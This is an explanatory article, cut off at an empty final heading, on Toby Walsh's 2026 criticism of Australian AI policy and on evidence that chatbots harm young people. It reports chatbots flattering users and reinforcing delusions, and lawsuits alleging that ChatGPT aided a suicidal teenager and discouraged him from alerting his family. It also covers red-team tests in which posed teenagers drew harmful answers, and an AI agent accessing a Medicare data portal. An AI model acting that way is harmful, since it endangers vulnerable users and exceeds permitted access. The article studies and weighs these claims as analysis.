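# Toby Walsh's criticism of Australia's AI safety plan

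## What Walsh said and the policy he was criticising

Toby Walsh is a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of New South Wales in Sydney and chief scientist of its AI institute. On 25 February 2026 he told the National Press Club of Australia, in Canberra, that the federal government was failing to regulate AI adequately and investing too little in it. He wanted dedicated AI legislation, independent expert advice for ministers, and more spending on research and on computing capacity inside Australia. He said his greatest fear was returning in three or four years to report that another generation of young Australians had been "sacrificed for the profits of Big Tech".

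The Press Club hosts speeches by politicians and other public figures, who then take questions from journalists. The National Press Club of Australia's event page, *Scientia Professor Toby Walsh*, gives the title of the talk as "AI, boom or doom". Walsh built his career in automated reasoning, the branch of AI that gets computers to solve logical problems, and has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015. He also knew the policy first-hand, as one of the 12 members of the temporary expert group that had advised the government on AI since 2024, and ministers had turned down his advice.

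Many accounts place the speech in March, probably because two legal scholars, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), wrote in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, a widely republished article of 6 March, that Walsh had spoken "last week". Walsh did give a lecture with almost the same title in March, but that was in Vienna on the 26th (TU Wien, *The AI Race*).

### The argument of the speech

Walsh argued that Australia needed new laws because AI causes harms that nobody had in mind when parliament wrote the existing ones. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he gave the example of deepfake nudes, since parliament had to pass a new law to make distributing them a crime. He also listed AI-enabled scams, chatbots that give dangerous medical advice, AI companions that weaken people's ties to each other, and the suicide of Adam Raine, an American teenager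 whose parents are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He then asked politicians what made Australia so special that it could enjoy the benefits of AI without the new laws other countries were passing, a question he said he had never heard answered well.

The deepfake example only partly supports Walsh. It shows that existing law had a gap, but parliament closed it with a narrow offence, without needing a general AI statute. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) summarises the ministers' position as a belief that Australia can take the benefits of AI and cope with the pitfalls.

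Walsh cited social media as a warning. Governments let the platforms grow for years before acting, and Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, which Walsh called a real success, came only in 2025. He expected AI to "supercharge" the same harms because it is more powerful and more persuasive. Bello y Villarino and Fraser describe the underlying problem through the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that rules are easy to change while nobody can foresee the need for them, and hard to change once the need is plain. Walsh argued that with AI the need is already plain. A government that prefers to wait can point to the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, that early rules may aim at the wrong thing.

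Walsh blamed the delay partly on industry. In *AI Expert Warns Australia Is Unprepared for 'Supercharged' Harms*, a report for the national broadcaster ABC, Burgess (2026) quoted him as saying that large technology companies had brought their lobbying to Canberra and had given more to political parties at the last election than mining companies had. Burgess gave no figures for this comparison. *Warning of 'supercharged harm' from unregulated AI* (2026), a report by the news agency AAP, adds his complaint that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trades in Australia while paying minimal tax.

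Walsh also complained, more personally, that the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice. He asked why ministers would refuse independent advice that experts gave free and in private, and promised that he and his former colleagues would now give it in public. A spokesperson for the industry minister replied, in Burgess's report, that a new AI Safety Institute would test systems, monitor them and advise on regulatory gaps "if and as they emerge", so that government would not rely "solely" on outsiders. This reply addresses expertise but not independence, because the institute is part of the minister's own department.

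Walsh also complained about funding, saying that Canada had invested about six times as much in AI as Australia over five years, and Singapore fifteen times as much. The government sounded similar on this point. The day before, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, had told a conference of economists that Australia must build AI itself and not "lease someone else's brainpower". Charlton even attacked hands-off regulation, which he described as a habit of the Liberal Party, the government's main conservative rival.

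### How the government arrived at its policy

Australia's Labor government, in office since 2022 under Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, has no single minister responsible for all the harms on Walsh's list. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, who succeeded Ed Husic in May 2025, handles most AI policy. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, is responsible for copyright, and the Treasury leads on scams.

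Labor lacks a majority in the Senate, the upper house, and senators from other parties use two procedures to find out what ministers have done. At Senate estimates, committee hearings held several times a year, they question ministers and public servants about spending and administration. The Senate can also vote to order a minister to produce documents. The minister must then table them (formally present them to parliament) or give a reason for refusing.

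The policy took shape in this order:

- 2024: The government sets up the temporary expert group. Husic promises a permanent panel of outside experts, the AI Advisory Body.
- September 2024: The government proposes mandatory guardrails, ten legal duties for high-risk AI.
- May 2025: Labor wins re-election and Ayres replaces Husic.
- August 2025: The government cancels the AI Advisory Body before appointing anyone to it, and makes no announcement.
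- December 2025: The government publishes the National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws and regulators. The mandatory guardrails are gone, and the AI Safety Institute, at a cost of about $30 million, is to supply expertise.
- February 2026: The public learns of the August decision from documents tabled in parliament. ABC's report dates the news to 24 February, the day before Walsh's speech.

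Ministers have presented the institute as their alternative to the panel. But they cancelled the panel some months before they published the plan, and in those months Australia had neither a permanent panel nor an institute. This meant no permanent panel could comment on the plan while officials were finishing it. The order of events cannot show why ministers made the choice or prove Walsh's suspicion of industry influence.

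In October 2026 Walsh kept his promise to go public, writing in *The Guardian* that parliament's joint committee on AI should have asked Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh then appeared before the committee himself, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions beforehand. By then the policy Walsh had attacked in February was already changing, as Albanese had announced legislated standards for AI in July. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that in November the government proposed a regulator after an AI agent had accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer.

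### Meta's income from scam advertisements

According to UNSW's *'Dangerously unprepared'* (2026), Walsh said in the speech that 10 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue, more than US$16 billion, came from advertisements for scams and banned goods. He said that if a tenth of the stock at The Good Guys, an Australian appliance chain, were counterfeit or illegal, people would want the consumer authorities to shut it by the weekend.

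Jeff Horwitz of Reuters first published the figure on 6 November 2025, in an article available in full in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In internal Meta documents he had obtained, staff projected in late 2024 that such advertising would bring in about 10 per cent of the year's revenue. The projection covered illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. In another document from the same months, staff put annual income from advertisements with clear signs of fraud at about US$7 billion.

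Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the 10 per cent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", that it included many legitimate advertisements, and that the company had since arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give. Weeks before Walsh spoke, Rima Amin, a Meta security policy manager, told an advertising conference in London that "real scams" might have made up 3 to 4 per cent of 2024 revenue. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) converts this to between US$5 billion and US$7 billion. The top of that range matches the internal figure for clear fraud. Walsh's sentence therefore accurately describes what Meta expected to earn from all prohibited advertising, but as a figure for scams alone it overstates the amount by a factor of two or three.

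Two of his inferences go beyond the documents. He told the audience that Meta earns about as much from scam advertisements in Australia as criminals earn from cocaine, but the Reuters totals are worldwide, and UNSW's account gives no source for an Australian figure. He also raised the scam advertisements as an example of AI-generated fraud, but Meta's staff counted advertisements by what they promoted, regardless of how they were made, so the total doesn't show how much of the fraud involved AI.

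The documents do support his broader argument about incentives. Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95 per cent or more. Below that threshold, a suspected scammer could keep advertising but had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Stone said the surcharge was meant to make such advertisers less competitive, and that scam reports and advertising revenue both fell in testing. Staff expected fines of up to US$1 billion, while the legally riskiest scam advertisements brought in US$3.5 billion every six months. According to a document from November 2024, the company's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to, though Stone denied this was company policy. If the document is right, weak regulation in a country leaves the people who live there more exposed to scams.

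When Walsh spoke, Australia already had a law on scams, the Scams Prevention Framework, but it did not yet bind the platforms. The framework places duties on whole industries once the government designates them, and in November 2025 the government was still consulting on which services to include (Australian Treasury, *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams*, 2025). The government designated banks, telecommunications companies and key digital platforms on 28 May 2026, and from 31 March 2027 they must take stronger action to prevent, detect and disrupt scams (Australian Treasury, *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams*, 2026). According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026), the maximum penalty is $50 million per contravention, and victims will be able to sue for damages.

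The framework supports both sides' arguments. It is new law, as Walsh said Australia needed, and it came slowly. But it is also technology-neutral, so a platform has the same duties whether a person or a machine wrote the advertisement. Europe has gone further, and on 3 December 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, in part by misjudging the risk from scam advertisements that use AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), from the American network ABC News, reports that Meta could be fined up to 6 per cent of its annual global revenue. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings.

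### Copyright

Walsh described the use of books, music and journalism to train AI models without consent or payment as theft, and said his own books were among the works taken. He had made the same charge a year earlier in a *Guardian* article, *I Have Been an AI Researcher for 40 Years* (Walsh, 2025), where he dismissed the companies' defence of "fair use", an American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. "Theft" is his moral and legal judgement, and the companies dispute it. Ikonomou, in *Call to protect Australia's cultural heritage from AI*, reports that Walsh also told the Press Club that Australia would lose its authors, filmmakers and musicians because they could no longer afford to live, and that the country might need new intellectual property laws to prevent this.

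The government had already sided with creators on the principle. Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian, had argued from the same Press Club stage in July 2025 that Australian copyright rules deterred companies from training or hosting models in the country. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had proposed an exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers copy works for training without permission. Pash (2025), in *No AI-ppetite for copyright changes*, reported that the government had refused to introduce one. Rowland announced the refusal in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* and asked an existing reference group to consider a paid collective licensing scheme and a cheaper forum for small infringement claims. When Walsh spoke four months later, the government had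 not yet given creators any new way to get paid.

That second problem proved harder. *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI companies were offering to pay into a fund for creatives, and that the idea met resistance. On 15 July Albanese used language close to Walsh's. *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (AdNews, 2026) reports his promise that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including control of the price. He called anything less "theft".

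Two months later, a leak revealed that ministers were considering ways to allow training on local content, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). The News Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders' groups wrote to Albanese on 19 October to object to one reported option, a legal safe harbour for developers that pay into a pool or sign a set number of deals. On 2 November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) protested against other options, including a statutory licence, under which the law permits the use and owners are paid but cannot refuse. Such a licence would pay artists but remove the control over price that Albanese had promised them in July. The government had not yet released any draft legislation. A parliamentary committee has since backed payment for creators, and a large plaintiff law firm is gauging interest in a class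 action, but Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, argues that neither step yet resolves the hard question.

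## Evidence that chatbots harm young people

Distressed teenagers certainly talk to chatbots, but Walsh's warning about another lost generation is right only if chatbots leave some of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The most detailed evidence comes from lawsuits over individual deaths. Company data and surveys cover far more people but cannot show whether chatbots caused any harm. Randomised trials could show this, but the best-known ones enrolled only adults.

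### How a chatbot could do harm

The proposed mechanism starts with training. Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text. People then compare alternative answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Because people often prefer answers that agree with them, this process can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and endorse what they say. A user who gets constant agreement may come back more often, confide more, and rely less on friends and family. This does most users no serious harm, but if someone is suicidal or losing touch with reality, an agreeable chatbot may reinforce a dangerous belief or keep chatting when a friend would have called for help.

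The evidence for sycophancy itself is good. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and described its answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026). *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. It also reported two experiments on quarrels between people, with 1,604 participants in all. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

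That result supports the first two steps of the mechanism, agreement and the wish to return. It doesn't support the last step, because the experiments measured attitudes to a quarrel, not mental health, and didn't include children.

In comments quoted by Information Age, Walsh made the stronger claim that chatbots are "designed to be sycophantic" and that "the careless people in Silicon Valley would make less money" if their products challenged users more. OpenAI denies this motive, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* that "our goal isn't to hold people's attention". A company can build a flattering chatbot without meaning to, and that chatbot could still harm a teenager. But intent matters a great deal in court, and the Raine family's case now depends partly on it.

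### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a Californian high school student, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company.

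The parents allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, helped him plan, and drew him away from his family. Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* that when Adam wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where his family would find it, ChatGPT urged him not to and proposed making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". The parents also allege that OpenAI knew, or could have known, that Adam was at risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's monitoring software had put 377 of his messages in its self-harm category, and the parents contend that nobody acted on them.

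In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint against OpenAI, changing the allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could bring higher damages. The new argument relies on the company's written rules for how its models should behave. As Ostrovsky explains, the July 2022 rules required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, just before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation", while still forbidding the model to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025 it introduced a list of disallowed content that omitted self-harm. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, called the changes an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

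Walsh relied on this argument at the Press Club, saying that policy documents "uncovered in the discovery phase of this trial" showed OpenAI making conscious decisions to remove safeguards in the weeks and months before Adam's death. His wording closely follows *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint written from the family's side. But that summary links to the documents on OpenAI's website, and Futurism also described the rules as public-facing. The case had not gone to trial, and nobody needed discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, to find the documents.

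The rules support only part of the accusation. The February 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), tells the model never to quit a conversation about mental health, but it also states that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" and gives a request for suicide methods as an example of what to refuse. OpenAI classed this ban as a platform-level rule, which overrides user-level rules such as the one about continuing the conversation. *News Alert* is therefore misleading when it describes the ban as downgraded to an instruction to "take care in risky situations", which is roughly the title of the chapter that contains the ban. There is also a respectable reason for the 2024 change, since a person in crisis who receives a stock refusal may stop asking for help.

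If the chats quoted in the complaint are accurate, ChatGPT's answers broke OpenAI's rules, which protect users only if the model is trained to follow them. Those violations would weaken the charge that OpenAI intended the result, but strengthen the older charge that it released GPT-4o without enough testing.

The family's side also points to timing. In January 2025 Adam had a few dozen chats a day, of which 1.6 per cent contained self-harm language, according to *News Alert*. By April he had about 300 a day and the share was 17 per cent, so the number of such chats had risen from perhaps one a day to roughly 50. The summary attributes the rise to the rule change in February. But a boy whose crisis was deepening would also have talked about it more, and with only one person's history there is nothing to compare the rise with. OpenAI could test the claim better by checking its records to see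 whether conversations about self-harm grew longer or more frequent among all users after February.

OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it, saying that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. PolitiFact reported that the company also argued he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) added that the complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts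 sealed.

The point about earlier suicidal thoughts is serious, because it makes it harder to prove that Adam would have lived without ChatGPT. The 100 referrals matter less than they might seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give harmful answers in between, and the family's case is about those answers. The argument from the terms of use is the weakest, since OpenAI had written detailed instructions for replying to suicidal users and so plainly expected to have some.

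No court has yet decided between these accounts. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated the Raine case with 11 others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order also paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over. Walsh spoke about the Raine case three weeks after the order. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families can win by proving that a defective design caused the harm only if it is a product. Otherwise, they must prove that OpenAI was careless.

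### The other lawsuits

The number of suits has risen quickly, but many of the plaintiffs are adults. Fortune (2025) reported that seven cases filed together in November 2025 concerned six adults and one teenager, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, and that four of the seven had died by suicide. According to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026), plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July 2026 to expect 50 or more suits, in litigation that could last for years.

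One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father said ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, kept talking after Mathias disclosed suicidal thoughts, and romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics. Adam Raine used a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but Mathias died six months after the company announced large improvements in how ChatGPT handled such conversations. If the allegations are true, those improvements did not work in every case.

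American states have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of advertising safety it did not deliver, particularly to parents. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. A state could prove false advertising without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so these cases are easier to win but provide less evidence about harm.

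Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often chatbots harm young people. People sue when the outcome was terrible, their lawyers select the worst exchanges, and cases where a chatbot persuaded someone to ring a helpline don't lead to lawsuits. The chat records can still show that a widely used product sometimes gives a suicidal teenager answers that no competent adult would give. That may be reason enough for a regulator to require better safeguards, even without an estimate of how many teenagers are at risk.

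### The figure of 1.2 million users

Walsh also told the Press Club that 1.2 million people a week send ChatGPT messages with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The phrase is OpenAI's, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), but the company published a percentage, 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Altman had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) noted. The multiplication is simple:

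0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first figure to 560,000 people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

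Walsh reported the figure correctly, but it is less certain than it sounds. OpenAI warns that its detection software produces false positives, and when an event is rare, these can outnumber the real cases. For example, if one user in 1,000 discusses suicidal plans in a given week, that is 800,000 people. Software that catches 90 per cent of them will flag 720,000. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 799,000 more, and over half of those flagged are false positives. These rates are invented, and the reported figure could instead be too low, since software can also miss people who only hint at their plans.

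Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Some people are suicidal in any week, and a product with 800 million users will have many of them as customers. A crisis helpline would record a far higher share of suicidal callers than 0.15 per cent, but that would not be evidence that helplines make people suicidal. To learn whether ChatGPT increases the number of suicidal people, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and do not use it, or follow the same people over time.

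The Raines' side uses an estimate by Altman that has the same weakness. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that perhaps 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT before ending their lives. He took the number of suicides worldwide, about 15,000 a week, and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, as a tenth of the world did. His calculation would give the same result even if ChatGPT had no effect or saved lives.

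OpenAI's figures show that the responsibility is large, because many people are affected if even a small fraction of these conversations go badly. But the company gave no breakdown by age or country, so the figures don't show how many young Australians are involved.

As evidence of harm in Australia, Walsh said that users or their relatives had been writing to him. One email described a chatbot telling someone they had "cracked the code" and were "the only one that could". The chatbot seems to have been reinforcing a delusion, which fits what is known about sycophancy. But the emails are anecdotal, and people who have had a frightening experience are more likely to write to a prominent critic of AI than people who have had a dull or helpful one. Walsh also did not give the writers' ages.

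### What surveys of young people show

Surveys show that teenagers now commonly use chatbots for company or advice. The largest is a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness than the others. Yet about 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots are generally replacing friends.

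Chatbot use may be linked with loneliness because chatbots isolate people, or because lonely people turn to chatbots for conversation. Both could be true of the same teenager. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with a survey that questions each person only once.

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). Of these, 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once, counting general chatbots used in a personal way. About a third found these conversations as satisfying as talking to friends, or more so. But 80 per cent of the users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

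In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025), McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous, and 93 per cent of those had found it helpful. This is the best sign of benefit in a sample that includes minors, but it measures satisfaction, not health. Cheng and colleagues found that people liked flattering answers more even when the answers made them less willing to repair a relationship, so satisfaction is a weak measure of benefit.

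### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to use a chatbot, which avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves. The best-known trial on loneliness is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. They had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

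The assigned differences had modest and mixed effects. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. The voices seemed to help at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People usually quote a different finding, that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this part of the trial has the same weakness as a survey. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is worse than not using one.

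A trial with a proper comparison group found a benefit. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot, a treatment chatbot built by clinicians and researchers at Dartmouth College, for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among Therabot users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, considerably more than on the waiting list. Some of the gain may come from expectation, since people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Staff also watched the conversations for signs of danger, a safeguard that teenagers do not have when they use a commercial chatbot alone.

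So a chatbot can help people in distress when specialists design it for that purpose and supervise its use. Neither trial enrolled anyone under 18, and four weeks is short compared with the seven months that Adam Raine used ChatGPT. Trials with minors would be difficult to run because no ethics committee would let researchers assign suicidal teenagers to a product they suspected of being dangerous.

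### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers can avoid that difficulty by posing as teenagers. Andrew Clark, an American psychiatrist, did this in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). He played three fictional teenagers and proposed six bad ideas to each of ten therapy and companion chatbots. One was a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 responses. Four chatbots supported at least half of the proposals, and none opposed all six. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is consistent with sycophancy.

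The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT for its report *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent 60 such prompts repeatedly through the developer interface and judged 53 per cent of the 1,200 responses harmful. They wrote the prompts to find failures, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary teenagers receive harmful responses, but it does show that a determined teenager could have obtained them with little effort.

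OpenAI's published tests suggest that developers can reduce the problem. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 hard cases, the October version met the company's standard 91 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for the version released in August. The score for conversations about emotional reliance rose from 50 to 97 per cent. However, OpenAI chose the cases and set the standard, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about what counts as a good answer. The tests also did not measure how the answers affected the people who read them.

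Both sides of the Australian debate can use these numbers. A government that prefers to wait can say that the industry is fixing the problem without new laws. Walsh could reply that OpenAI made an improvement this large within two months, after the Raines had sued, and could have done so before releasing the earlier models.

### The comparison with social media

Walsh had compared chatbots with social media before he gave the speech. In 2025 he told The Australian that "social media should've been a practice run" and urged politicians to consider banning companion chatbots for the young (*Experts alarmed over chatbot harm to teens*). Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, said the risks were in many ways "much more dangerous" than those of social media. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was also particularly concerned about AI companions.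 All three gave informed opinions, but none cited a study comparing the two technologies.

Social media's own effects are not settled, though the comparison also assumes they are. Orben and Przybylski's *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019) found, in surveys of 355,358 adolescents, that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Experiments suggest some real effect. Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) that they became slightly happier. Averages like these can hide serious harm to a minority, the group Walsh is worried about, but they don't support the idea that a whole generation has been damaged.

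The harms of social media also don't all apply to chatbots. Much of what worries parents about social media comes from other people, such as bullies, predators, and peers whose lives look better, and a chatbot conversation includes no other users. The danger is that the conversation is private and can go on indefinitely, and that the chatbot responds directly to what the user discloses, whereas a social media feed only supplies more of whatever the user has been looking at. A chatbot could therefore do more harm than a feed to someone in crisis, or more good, depending on how it responds.

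The comparison with social media works much better for commercial incentives. Social media companies earn more when people stay longer, and the American states now accuse OpenAI of pursuing engagement in the same way. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the states' claims resemble those against Meta, which reached a settlement with attorneys general in August 2026. The case for early regulation is stronger for chatbots in one respect, because a chatbot company holds a written record of every answer it gave, whereas researchers have had to infer the harm of social media feeds from how much time people spend on them. A regulator with access to those records could check how a product treats distressed children without waiting a decade for the population studies.

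## The expert advisory body that was never appointed

The evidence on chatbots is mixed, so ministers need people who can interpret it for them. The AI Advisory Body was supposed to provide some of that help, and Walsh saw its cancellation as a refusal of independent advice. The government maintains that it found a better way to get advice, but documents it later had to release show that officials were working on a somewhat different explanation at the time.

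### A temporary group and a permanent one

The government promised a permanent expert advisory body while it was still setting up a temporary one, and people have confused the two ever since. In January 2024 the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* listed an expert advisory body among its immediate actions. The temporary expert group came first, and Husic (2024) named its 12 members in *New artificial intelligence expert group*. They had first met on 2 February and were due to finish on 30 June. Besides Walsh, they included Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency CSIRO, the intellectual property barrister Angus Lang, and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural property. Most members worked at universities, and none came from a large technology company.

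The group had the narrow task of advising the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on options for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings, according to its terms of reference, which the Copyright Agency reproduced in *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024). The department consulted the group while developing the guardrails, and the government had wound the group up by December 2025.

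The permanent body would have had a wider job and no end date. Under the same terms of reference, it would have given policymakers and regulators continuing access to technical and regulatory expertise. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) describes its purpose as providing independent advice from civil society, industry and academia on AI's opportunities and risks. According to AAP's *Budget reveals plans to generate AI rules, restrictions*, the body's first job would have been to identify high-risk uses of AI.

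The May 2024 budget funded the advisory body as part of a $21.6 million measure. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* shows that the measure also paid for bringing the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI, into the department. Some later reports treat the whole sum as the advisory body's budget. The department gives one total for both over five years, while iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) and Digital Health CRC's *May 2024 Budget Wrap* (2024) give the same total over four. Without a separate figure for the advisory body, it is unclear how much the government saved by cancelling it, or whether it would have been cheaper than the AI Safety Institute.

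Both articles also place the advisory body inside the industry department, which now houses the institute, although the body's members would have been independent.

### The search for members

The Senate ordered the minister to produce the department's records of the search. According to Information Age, 275 people applied, and by February 2025 the department had shortlisted 12. Husic, who was still industry minister, contacted the 12 and asked for the documents needed to appoint them, but they then heard nothing for six months.

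The May election explains part of this delay, since by convention governments avoid significant appointments during a campaign. Ayres could also reasonably have wanted to review the list once he replaced Husic. But neither explains why the nominees heard nothing in the nearly three months after he took over.

Ayres had made his decision by early August. Evans (2026) reports in *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts* that on 7 August one of the minister's advisers emailed the department to ask when it would tell the candidates, adding that it "would be good to coordinate the response to any potential concerns". The department proposed to tell the 12 nominees and have its contractor tell everyone else who had applied. The minister's office approved only telling the nominees. The adviser wrote that officials could deal with other applicants "on a case-by-case basis"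 if they enquired.

More than 260 applicants therefore received no notice that the positions no longer existed. Letters to that many people would almost certainly have reached a journalist. The published extracts do not show that the adviser was trying to avoid press coverage, but the decision stayed out of the news for another four months.

The department assured the nominees by email that the decision was "not a reflection on any individual". By then it had spent $188,337 on advertising, recruitment, background checks and independent probity advice, or about $15,700 for each nominee. This is less than 1 per cent of the $21.6 million measure. The spending is a minor part of the case against the government, which had a vetted list of experts in February and did not use it.

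News reports differ on some of the details:

- Evans refers to 270 experts and Information Age to 275 applicants. Evans also says that the department did not inform 264 applicants, although subtracting 12 from 275 leaves 263.
- Evans says it took 15 months to narrow the field. But the 15 months run from the budget in May 2024 to the cancellation in August 2025, and the department had its 12 names after about nine.
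- Region (2026), a Canberra news site, reported that the government scrapped the body a few months after announcing it. The true interval was more than a year.
- Information Age says at one point that the government abandoned the body late in 2025, but its own account of the emails puts the decision in August.

Evans makes a more serious mistake in calling Walsh a member of the scrapped body, which never had any members. Walsh belonged to the temporary group, which also numbered 12. He complains that the government ignored the advice he gave as a member of that group. He also complains that by scrapping the permanent body, ministers closed off the way for outsiders to keep advising them.

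### How the decision became public

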